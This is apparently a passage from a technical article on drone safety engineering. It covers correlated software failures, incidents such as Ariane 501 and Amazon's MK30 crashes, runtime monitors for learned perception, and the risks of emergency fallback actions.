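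John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

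Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

The published counts also make it possible to work out what voting would have achieved. There are 2,925 ways to pick three programs out of 27. Averaged over all of them, at least two of the three fail on about 37 cases in a million, while a single program fails on about 700. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, whereas with independent failures the factor would have been more than 600. (That 19 also appears in the table above is a coincidence.)

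The students did not need to copy from one another for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and different programmers tend to stumble on the same hard ones. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Over all inputs, the probability that two separately written programs both fail is:

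probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. However strictly the programmers were kept apart, two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 100 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

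Avižienis and his colleagues objected that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had not followed a disciplined enough process, and that better specification and testing would have removed many of the shared mistakes before voting. *In Search of Effective Diversity* (1988), by Avižienis, Michael Lyu and Werner Schütz, describes their own trial, in which six teams wrote automatic landing software for an airliner, each in a different programming language. They found very few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the claim of independence, because people were using it to calculate reliability, and that they had never said voting was useless.

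Knight and Leveson were right that separate authorship does not guarantee independent failures. One well-measured counterexample is enough to show this, and a good result from another team on another problem doesn't refute it. But the experiment used students writing one fairly small program, so it can't establish what proportion of failures would be shared in professional flight software, which might be lower. It also doesn't rule out that a designer could force programs to differ, for instance by requiring different algorithms, so that inputs that are hard for one are easy for another.

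Even when the method is carried out well, all the teams work from the same specification. If three teams had written Watchkeeper's landing software from its actual specification, all three versions would have allowed the altimeters to open the touchdown window at 110 m, and a vote among them would not have caught the error.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, was lost on 4 June 1996 after its active inertial reference unit and its backup failed from the same software error. The two units had identical hardware and software. The European inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the error to a few lines of code reused from Ariane 4. The code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number had never reached that limit on Ariane 4, but it exceeded it on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal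 speed faster.

About 37 seconds into the flight, the number grew too large in a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, and the spare unit shut down. Within 72 milliseconds the active unit shut down for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer treated that data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke up.

The board found that the designers had mainly planned for random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to an identical backup is a sensible response to those. But when a number was too large for the program, the backup was certain to fail too, because it was receiving almost the same input.

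### Two delivery drones at Pendleton

Amazon lost two drones to a shared fault on 16 December 2024, at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, which take off vertically on six propellers and cruise on wings. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m., one MK30 delivered a package to a mock house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). One caught fire on the ground, according to GeekWire, but nobody was hurt.

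Having six propellers gives a multirotor some protection against losing one motor. That didn't help here, because the software registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, and a single shutdown decision stopped all six. The decision would have been right on the ground, where a spinning propeller is dangerous to anyone nearby.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its record for one of the two aircraft, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The record lists the result as a loss of engine power, although nothing suggests that the motors were faulty.

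The cause of the altitude error is less certain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the drones' lidar more prone to error in rain, and that both drones were flying in light rain. DroneDJ (2025) describes the change as an increase in the sensors' sensitivity. But according to the board's final report, as cited in FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, there was no rain in the area that day.

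The weather entry in the NTSB record doesn't settle whether it rained. It reads "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), meaning that visibility and distance from cloud were good enough for a pilot to fly by sight, which is possible in light rain. A final report should normally carry more weight than earlier documents, so the rain is best treated as unconfirmed. The probable cause holds either way, because it attributes the crashes to the update and mentions neither rain nor lidar. The dispute does matter for the remedy, though. If rain was the trigger, keeping the drones on the ground in wet weather would have prevented the crashes, but otherwise the same software could have produced a false landing on a dry day.

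#### The missing switches

The previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the body that the ground pushes in when the drone lands. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Three people familiar with the matter said the MK30 has no such backup sensor.

If the source described the MK27's logic correctly, both switches would have indicated flight and outvoted a false lidar reading of a landing at 66 m, so the motors would have kept running. A prong also works on a different principle from a laser, so neither rain nor an update to the lidar's software would be likely to push it in.

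Amazon called the report misleading. Spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches' function, that the MK30 is safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed the design.

Part of this objection is sound. The two switches are the same kind of part, exposed to the same mud and hard landings. If both stuck in the pressed position, they could outvote a correct lidar and stop the motors in the air. Thales had dropped Watchkeeper's landing switch because of similar worries. Amazon also had reasons to simplify the MK30. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that it removed the switches because it no longer planned to land in customers' gardens, as it had intended to with the MK27.

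None of this shows that whatever replaced the switches on the MK30 was adequate in December 2024, when it did not stop two false landings within four minutes. A design can be more reliable overall and still have lost its protection against one fault. We would need the landing logic of both models to determine how much the switches would have helped, and Kudrna declined to describe how the MK30 senses altitude. She said that Amazon now uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading can't cause an accident. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* includes the same assurance. If the inputs are independent, they restore the kind of cross-check that the MK27 had.

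In January 2025, another Amazon spokesperson, Sam Stephenson, told the press that the MK30 is designed to respond safely to unknown events in a known way, and that its overall architecture had performed as expected (DRONELIFE, 2025). This earlier statement is harder to accept, because stopping the motors at 66 m, though a known response, is not safe.

#### A fleet as a set of copies

That the two crashes came four minutes apart is evidence of a shared cause. If unrelated faults brought down one flight in 1,000, the flight after a crash would still have a one in 1,000 chance of crashing. These two drones had the same design and were flying at the same place on the same morning, and the NTSB's finding suggests that the update was the shared factor that mattered.

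The failures of 100 identical drones are therefore not independent. One bad update can ground or destroy many of them in a morning, and a replacement drone would be exposed to the same fault. Operators can limit this by installing an update on a few aircraft first and leaving the others on the old version for a while. Amazon was testing the update at a closed range, which kept the crashes away from the public. GeekWire quotes the company as saying that such tests are meant to push the aircraft past their limits.

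A test range can reveal only the faults that its conditions trigger. Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused deliveries on 17 January 2025. It said the crashes were not the main reason. FLYING reported that the company had found that dust in the Arizona desert was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors. Amazon said this could produce wrong altitude data only in extremely rare cases. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

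### Interference with radio and satellite navigation

An aircraft's control link and its satellite navigation both depend on weak radio signals from far away, even though they use different equipment and usually different frequencies, and a broken antenna on one does not affect the other. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 km up, and its signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The control signal is stronger, but it also weakens with distance, so at 2 km the aircraft receives a quarter of the power it would at 1 km.

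Random breakdowns would rarely disable a drone's communication link and its navigation at the same time. Deliberate interference can, because someone trying to stop the drone has a reason to attack both. The failures are then not independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. If each system is unavailable on one flight in 1,000, the product is one in a million, but near a battlefield the chance of losing both may be close to the chance of losing either one.

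Losing the control link and satellite navigation together is particularly bad because each serves as the backup for the other, so neither fallback works as planned. A drone that loses only its link commonly flies home by satellite navigation, while one that loses only satellite navigation can often rely on its operator to steer by the camera picture.

Extra satellite receivers do not solve the problem, because receivers on the same aircraft pick up the same interference. If someone transmits false navigation signals, which engineers call spoofing, all three receivers may report the same wrong position, leaving the voter no disagreement to detect. ASSURE concludes that the off-the-shelf sensors on drones are relatively easy to spoof and recommends a defence called watermarking. In its usual form, the flight controller adds small, secret variations to its commands and checks that the sensor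 readings show the aircraft responding to them. A false signal prepared without knowledge of the variations won't contain the right response.

In August 2025, a drone carrying explosives came down in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. Nobody was hurt. Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for a target in Russia, and that Russian satellite jamming and other electronic warfare had probably driven it off course. The public evidence for a loss of navigation is clearer than for the loss of a control link, since long-range attack drones often follow a preset route without such a link.

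When many drones fly together, they are exposed to the same attacks and interference, and ASSURE found that cyber-attacks have much more pronounced effects on such groups. Unintentional interference can also bring down several aircraft at once. Early accounts of the Vivid Sydney losses did not establish that anyone had caused the suspected interference on purpose.

A backup that does not use radio is more likely to keep working. Accelerometers and gyroscopes need no outside signal, so a drone can still use them to keep its balance and, for a short time, to estimate its position. But a steady acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 450 m after five. Cameras that track the ground can slow this drift, though not in fog or over featureless water.

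By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were flying large numbers of small drones on optical fibre, which unreels behind the aircraft and carries the operator's commands and the camera picture. Radio interference can't disrupt the fibre, and the operator can steer by the picture without satellite navigation. But the fibre can snag on a tree or break, and then the operator loses both control and the picture at once.

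## How can a machine tell that it has left the conditions it was built for?

Spare parts and voting help when something on board fails, but not when everything works and the aircraft meets conditions its designers did not plan for. For example, showing that a drone can land with a 2 kg load in a wind of 12 metres per second does not establish how it will land in a wind of 18 metres per second.

Makers design an aircraft for a stated range of weather, terrain, traffic, payload and equipment health, called its operational design domain. The aircraft can leave this range without any part breaking, for example when the wind rises or someone puts up a crane. It can respond only if something detects the change.

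### Writing the conditions down

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides a full description of operating conditions into two parts. The first is a list of parameters, such as height and speed, with a permitted range for each. The second is a description of how the parameters affect one another, such as how the right landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The ranges can be fairly obvious, but the relationships are often almost impossible to specify in advance.

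The combination of wind, distance and battery charge can be unsafe for a drone even when each is within its permitted range. Suppose a drone with six minutes of battery left is 3 km from home and flies at 15 metres per second through the air. In still air, the trip home takes 3 minutes 20 seconds. Against a wind of 10 metres per second, the drone covers only 5 metres of ground each second and needs ten minutes, so its battery runs out on the way. To get home in six minutes, it must cover 8.3 metres of ground each second, so at that distance and charge it can handle a headwind of at most 6.7 metres per second.

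Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the boundary from recorded data instead of relying only on experts. Their method scores a new condition by how close it is to the recorded ones. In a simplified version with one parameter, each recorded point contributes:

a = exp(−½ (d / w)²)

Here d is the distance from the recorded point, and w sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The contributions combine as:

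total score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

If the records contain flights in winds of 4 and 8 metres per second and w is 1 metre per second, a wind of 5 scores about 0.61 and a wind of 12 about 0.0003. A condition counts as inside the boundary if its score reaches a threshold. Designers set the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary conditions they are willing to reject by mistake.

The method handles gaps in the data well. In one test, Christensen and colleagues left a region of conditions out of the data for a collision-avoidance system. A simpler method, which wraps a surface around the outermost recorded points, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. Their method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% after they added examples from the region as forbidden points.

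It also rejects many safe conditions. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of ordinary conditions, it recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for one collision-avoidance system and 46% for another, because the records did not cover large parts of the valid range. Many of those test conditions would be rare in service, so it would reject a smaller share of actual flights.

A more basic limitation is that the records show only where aircraft have flown, which may not be where flying is safe. If a fleet has often flown through icing cloud without an accident, a boundary drawn from those records will include icing cloud.

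### Measured, unmeasured and unlisted conditions

An uncrewed aircraft's software can estimate the wind speed and compare it with the aircraft's limit. A winged drone does this by comparing its speed through the air with its speed over the ground. If it flies straight into the wind at an airspeed of 20 metres per second and satellite navigation shows a ground speed of 12, the headwind is 8. A multirotor can estimate the wind from how far it has to lean to stay in one place.

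Gusts make it harder to tell when the wind has exceeded the aircraft's limit. The software can average the wind over several seconds to avoid an alarm at every gust, but this delays the response to a real change. If the limit is 12 metres per second and the wind jumps from 6 to 18, a ten-second average takes five seconds to reach the limit. Designers can compensate by setting a warning level below the limit, so that the aircraft turns back early. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, also suggest a margin around the expected conditions. They caution that the edge of those conditions can be hard to detect, and that nobody has settled how to check whether a written set of conditions is right.

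Checking against a limit doesn't help much if someone has entered the wrong value. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. According to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the NTSB found that the flight area was 59 feet (18 m) out of place, which brought the show closer to the spectators. The pilot also hadn't updated the geofence, the virtual boundary that the drones must not cross. The drone reached 66 miles per hour, fast enough to cover 18 m in about 0.6 seconds. Sky Elements, which ran the show, accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots at each show and an independent check of the settings.

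A new obstacle can put an aircraft outside the conditions it was built for, but many aircraft detect such obstacles poorly or not at all. Designers may rely on a map or a survey to keep a drone's route clear of buildings, cranes and wires. Javed, in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, describes an MK30 that had just dropped a parcel at a house in Michigan when it hit a thin cable on its way up. It damaged a neighbour's garage but hurt nobody. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, said that some places are not mapped well enough and that aircraft probably need more detection on board.

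A thin cable is hard to detect with a camera. A cable 1 cm thick and 20 m away covers about 0.03 degrees of the view. In a camera that spreads 90 degrees across 4,000 pixels, the cable is little more than one pixel wide.

Designers set no limits for conditions they did not foresee, such as the cloud that misled Watchkeeper's altimeters, so software cannot recognize these conditions by checking sensor readings against limits. It can detect only their effects, such as a camera image unlike any it has processed before, or a difference between how the aircraft moves and how its model predicts it will move. Engineers also use this difference in motion to detect broken parts.

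### Why an undetected crossing leaves no guaranteed fallback

Designers usually test a fallback action assuming it will start while the aircraft is still within the conditions it was built for, or just as it reaches their limits. If nothing detects that the aircraft has crossed those limits, the crossing will not trigger the fallback. Something else, such as a low battery, may trigger it later, but by then the aircraft may be in conditions where nobody has shown that the fallback works.

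Suppose the returning drone has a top airspeed of 15 metres per second, a wind limit of 12, and a fallback of flying home. Flying into a wind at that limit, it still gets 3 metres closer to home each second, so the fallback works if the battery lasts. If the software doesn't detect that the wind has passed the limit, and the headwind has reached 16 metres per second by the time the low-battery warning comes, the drone will head for home at full speed but be blown 60 metres further away every minute.

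*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in road vehicles. An automated car reaches roadworks that its software can't handle, so a remote operator drives it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator can't bring the car to a safe stop, and the software is already outside the conditions in which it can do so reliably. An international standard requires a fallback when a vehicle reaches the edge of its operating conditions, but this car had crossed that edge before the link failed. The paper calls the result an undefined state.

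They propose drawing the boundary around the places and conditions in which the vehicle can still carry out its fallback, instead of those in which it can do its normal job. The wind limit of 6.7 metres per second calculated above is one such boundary. The idea is sensible, because a vehicle that stays inside the boundary always has a fallback available. But it depends on knowing where the vehicle is relative to the boundary, so it gives no protection against a condition that nobody measures.

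### The Tolleson collisions

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire. The times below come from the NTSB's narratives, which *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reprints.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site about 1.25 miles (2 km) from Amazon's delivery centre |
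| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 46 m west of the crane, at a height of about 61 m |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 49 m east of the crane, after a four-second drop |

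The planned route was about 200 feet (61 m) above the ground, and the crane operator put the top of the crane at about 197 feet, so the drones would have had only about 3 feet of clearance. The operator estimated that they hit the crane lower down, between 150 and 165 feet, and the narratives do not explain the difference.

NTSB Reports, an independent index of the board's investigations, lists calm wind and 10 miles of visibility for the first collision, so a monitor that checked only the weather would not have detected a problem.

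Amazon normally scanned for obstructions twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane raised just after the morning scan could stand on a route for about five hours before the next scan. This crane had already arrived when the crew made its scan, but it had not yet been raised.

Amazon completed an internal review within a day. Its spokesperson Terrence Clark said the company was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. Amazon resumed deliveries in Arizona on 3 October, with extra visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

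The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) disagreed in its comments on a proposed FAA rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. AOPA (2025) declined to speculate about the cause, but wrote that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists". The accident suited the association's argument for stricter detection requirements, just as a finding of no fault suited Amazon.

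Amazon's statement may be true in a narrow sense. AOPA pointed out that the company had advertised the MK30 as having "a best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles". If that system should have been able to detect a crane boom at cruising height, it failed twice. If Amazon never designed it to do so, both drones may have worked as specified, but the specification relied on a survey that was almost three hours old. That would still be a systemic problem like Watchkeeper's, in which every part meets its requirement but the requirement is inadequate.

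The second drone left seven minutes after the first collision, which strengthens the association's case. When the first drone's data stopped in mid-flight, Amazon had a sign that something on the route might be wrong, and the second drone was still at its base. A simple rule could have held back every flight on that route until someone knew what had happened. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to have thought of cranes, so it also works for conditions that nobody has listed. It is unclear from the narratives why the second drone left, or whether Amazon's staff knew about the loss by then.

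The NTSB has not settled the dispute. In late August 2026 its record was still a factual report with no probable cause.

### Checking learned perception for unfamiliar input

A drone that picks a landing site from a camera image usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Nobody can list every scene the network might misread, so designers add more general checks.

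*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses runway detection during landing as its test case. It distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that look for input unlike the training data, and monitors that check the network's own behaviour. The distinction matters because unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A network that was never trained on pictures of snowy runways may still find the runway in one, and it may also miss a runway in an ordinary picture.

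The simplest check uses the network's confidence. The network gives each possible answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in an answer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all answers

If an image classifier gives "clear ground" a score of 4 and "obstacle" a score of 1, its confidence in clear ground is 95%. Scores of −1 and −4 also give 95%, because only the difference between them counts. In the second case, the image may resemble neither category (it might show a frozen pond, for example), but the percentage doesn't show this. One remedy is to look at the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 57 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes a measure based on this sum. However, some unfamiliar images produce high scores, and the measure fails to detect them.

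Another check measures how much a new image differs from the training images. The network reduces each image to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the software calculates how far the new image's list is from those of the training images. Snow would probably stand out if every training image showed summer, but a thin crane boom might not, because it changes only a small part of the picture.

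Designers can also train several networks and compare their answers. If five networks put the runway at 405, 408, 409, 410 and 412 m, the image probably resembles the ones they were trained on. If they put it at 250, 330, 410, 540 and 620 m, at least four of them are badly wrong and the software should not use the average. This method requires several times as much computing, and agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because networks trained on the same pictures can share the same gaps, just as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared mistakes. For example, if none of the training pictures included a crane boom, all five networks may report clear sky when one is in the way.

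### Detection and false alarms in a simulated drone

A monitor can also watch the commands that steer the aircraft, without examining the software that produces them. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, tested this on simulated flights past obstacles with the PX4 autopilot. They had noticed that before a flight becomes unsafe, the drone often turns one way and then the other as the software keeps changing its planned path.

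One monitor for drones is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on the headings commanded during flight well away from obstacles. It reconstructs steady headings accurately and erratic ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. People labelled each test flight as safe or unsafe, depending mainly on whether the drone crashed or came too close to an obstacle.

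Khatiri and colleagues used two sets of test flights, one designed mainly to provoke danger and the other to be more varied. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the researchers' labels, show how a monitor would have performed if it had detected hesitation perfectly.

| Result | Flights designed to provoke danger | More varied flights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights detected | 120 of 138 (87%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
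| Safe flights with a false alarm | 42 of 404 (10.4%) | 17 of 164 (10.4%) |
| Unsafe flights a perfect monitor would detect | 123 of 138 (89%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Safe flights with a false alarm from a perfect monitor | 43 of 404 (10.6%) | 16 of 164 (9.8%) |

A better neural network would therefore not have helped much. The main limitation is that hesitation does not reliably indicate danger. Some drones flew into an obstacle without hesitating, and others hesitated and then found a safe path.

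The drone was moving slowly as it searched for a path, so the warnings came on average 42 to 50 seconds before it was within a metre of an obstacle, even though it was already only about 3.5 m away. The first Tolleson drone averaged about 20 metres per second between its base and the crane, and at that speed it would cover 3.5 m in less than a fifth of a second. The Tolleson drone also held a steady course until its data stopped, so a monitor designed to detect hesitation would probably have given no warning.

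Lowering the threshold for an alarm detects more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports this trade-off for a monitor that detects damaged propeller blades on a six-rotor drone. At a threshold that detects 80% of the damage, the false-alarm rate is 20.4%. It rises to 46.0% at 90% detection and to 69.4% at 95%.

The paper describes the 20.4% as acceptable because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable if an alarm means that a mechanic inspects the blades after the flight, but much harder to defend if it makes the drone land immediately, wherever it is.

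### When a monitor causes more crashes than it prevents

A fallback action carries some risk of its own, and a false alarm exposes a healthy aircraft to that risk. The calculation below shows how much this can matter, using illustrative inputs rather than data from a real fleet.

Suppose a fleet has one real emergency in 10,000 flight hours, and half of all unhandled emergencies end in a crash. Without a monitor, the fleet would average 0.5 crashes in that time. The operator then adds a monitor that detects 99% of emergencies and raises ten false alarms in the same period. Each alarm starts a fallback action, such as an emergency landing or a switch to a backup controller.

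The monitor misses 0.01 emergencies, which lead to 0.005 crashes. The aircraft use the fallback 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 times, almost always for no reason. The result depends on how often the fallback itself ends in a crash:

| Design | Crashes from unhandled emergencies | Crashes from the fallback | Total per 10,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fallback crashes once in 50 uses | 0.005 | 0.22 | About 0.22 |
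| Fallback crashes once in 20 uses | 0.005 | 0.55 | About 0.55 |

The monitor detects 99% of emergencies and, with the safer fallback, prevents more than half of the crashes. But with the riskier fallback, the fleet would be better off without a monitor.

The break-even point follows from a simple rule:

highest worthwhile crash rate of the fallback = share of alarms that are real × crash rate of unhandled emergencies

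Here 0.99 of 10.99 alarms, or 9%, are real. Half of that is 4.5%, so the monitor is worth having only if the fallback crashes less than about once in 22 uses.

A monitor that detects fewer emergencies can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a second monitor detects only 90% of emergencies but raises one false alarm instead of ten. It misses ten times as many emergencies, and those misses cause 0.05 crashes. But the aircraft use the fallback only 1.9 times. If one in 50 uses of the fallback ends in a crash, the total is about 0.09 crashes, compared with 0.22 for the monitor that detects 99%.

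The calculation assumes that the fallback is equally dangerous in a real emergency and in a false alarm. It is probably more dangerous in a real emergency, when the aircraft may be damaged or the wind too strong. The calculation also counts all crashes equally, although an operator might accept several crashes in empty fields to prevent one in a crowded street.

False-alarm rates in published tests show how much a monitor may have to improve. If a fleet made half-hour flights and its monitor raised false alarms as often as Khatiri and colleagues' did in simulated flights designed to provoke danger, 10,000 flight hours would bring about 2,080 false alarms. With one real emergency in those hours, the fallback would have to crash the aircraft less than once in about 4,800 uses. Ordinary flights would set off fewer alarms, so the real requirement would be less strict. Even so, a brief hover while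 another sensor checks the path is much more likely to meet it than an immediate landing on unfamiliar ground.

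## Which emergency action is safe, and when does it make things worse?

Designers can choose from seven main fallback actions for an aircraft to take once a monitor or pilot detects a problem: continue the flight, hover, return home, land at once, glide to a chosen site, open a parachute or cut the motors. None of these is safe in every emergency, because each depends on equipment, height or clear space that the aircraft may no longer have.

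### What each action needs

| Action | Position | Motor power | Clear space | Height or time | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Yes | For the whole flight | The planned route | Time before the fault gets worse | The fault is growing |
| Hover | Yes, or the aircraft drifts | Yes | The air around it | Battery time | The battery is low or another aircraft is approaching |
| Return home | Yes | Enough to beat the wind | The whole way back | Often minutes | Trees, buildings or a headwind lie in the way |
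| Land at once | No, but it needs its height | For the descent | The ground below | Up to a minute or so | People, traffic or water are below |
| Glide to a site | Yes | None, but the controls need electricity | The path and the site | Enough height to get there | The wind or a turn uses up the height |
| Parachute | No | None | The ground downwind | Enough height to open | The aircraft is too low, or the wind carries it towards a road |
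| Cut the motors | No | None | The ground below and ahead | None | Anyone is below |

Hovering is the easiest action to undo, so it suits an alarm that may be false. But it drains the battery without bringing the aircraft closer to the ground, and a winged drone that can't hover has to circle instead.

Wind changes how far an aircraft can glide and where it lands under a parachute. A small aeroplane that can glide 1 km from a height of 100 m in still air covers only about 670 m into a headwind of 5 metres per second, so it cannot reach a field 800 m upwind. If the same aeroplane opens a parachute at 100 m and sinks at 5 metres per second, a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 160 m downwind before it lands.

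A fallback chosen before take-off may not suit the place where the aircraft has to use it. A drone builder writing for AOPA describes flying a multirotor among trees when it reached its programmed distance limit. It climbed to 5 m, headed straight for home and hit the trees before the builder could take over. The builder also mentions a new DJI Mavic that landed in water when its battery ran low. Both aircraft followed their settings. The builder advises choosing the fallback separately for each part of a flight and, near people or buildings, considering one that makes the aircraft hover and sounds an alarm at the control station.

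An aircraft can also lose its options one after another. On 19 November 2020, police were flying a DJI Matrice 210 over Poole, England. DroneXL (2022) reports that one of its two batteries switched off shortly after take-off, which reduced its top speed, and that the pilot's screen displayed a warning to "fly with caution". A strong wind then blew the drone out of the pilot's sight, and the control link failed, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in *DJI Matrice M210, anniversary statement* (2021). The AAIB's *Final Report UAV DJ Matrice M210, manoeuvring, Poole Dorset UK* (2022) states that the drone then hit a house while landing automatically.

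The drone at Poole could not return home once the wind was stronger than its reduced top speed. It could still land, but by then it had drifted to where nobody could see what was below. Landing at the first warning would probably have kept it in view, but the warning did not include an instruction to land.

Even when two actions are possible, the better one can depend on a number nobody knows in flight. Suppose a motor is overheating, the flight home takes four minutes, and a crash on the way would have a 10% chance of injuring someone. Landing at once takes half a minute, but the ground below is unfamiliar, so even a controlled landing has a 1% chance of injuring someone.

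| Chance that the motor fails, per minute | Chance of injury if it returns | Chance of injury if it lands at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.25% |

These inputs are invented, but they show why a fixed rule such as "always return home" can't be right for every fault. In this example, the two actions are equally risky when the motor has about a 3% chance of failing each minute. A temperature sensor can show that a motor is hot without providing a reliable estimate of that chance.

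### What an aircraft loses with its position

An aircraft that has lost its position estimate can't follow its route, find its way home or glide to a chosen field. It can still stay level and hold its height, but it can't hover over one spot unless a camera or an operator can detect how far the wind has moved it.

Landing at once is then usually the least drastic action left, but the wind may carry the aircraft sideways as it descends. A multirotor that only keeps itself level will speed up until it drifts at nearly the speed of the wind. If it descends from 60 m at 3 m/s in a 6 m/s wind, it can land up to 120 m away.

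Even without wind, a drone that drifts indoors can soon hit a wall. The AAIB (2025) reports that in June 2024 a drone filming inside a building in Northumberland lost its satellite position, drifted into a wall and fell onto a film extra.

A wrong position estimate can be worse than none, because the aircraft keeps acting on it. The AAIB investigated a drone that left a 540-drone display over Durham on 29 March 2025. The display area was about 50 m across, and the organisers kept people out of a 60 m zone around it. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of position and height. It climbed to 196 m, outside its geofence, and the motors cut automatically. The drone fell into a hedge 50 m beyond the edge of the empty zone.

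Cutting the motors needs no position estimate, but deciding when to cut them at a boundary does. The empty zone also has to be wider for drones flying higher, because a drone keeps moving sideways as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 196 m takes 6.3 seconds, during which a drone moving sideways at 10 metres per second would travel 63 m. An empty zone 60 m wide is enough for a low drone but may be too narrow for one far above the display.

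### How long a fall takes, and how hard it ends

The higher of the two Amazon MK30s that stopped their motors in mid-air at Pendleton in December 2024 was at 217 feet, or 66.1 m. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a later MK30 accident lists a maximum weight of 82 pounds, or 37.2 kg. For a drone of that weight, ignoring air resistance:

time to fall = √(2 × height ÷ g) = √(2 × 66.1 ÷ 9.81) = 3.7 seconds

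energy on landing = mass × g × height = 37.2 × 9.81 × 66.1 = about 24,100 joules

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The energy is about 350 times the French limit of 69 joules, which the drone exceeds after falling 19 centimetres. If air resistance halved the landing speed, the drone would still have about 6,000 joules. With a parachute that slowed it to 5 metres per second, it would land with 465 joules, so it would still need empty ground.

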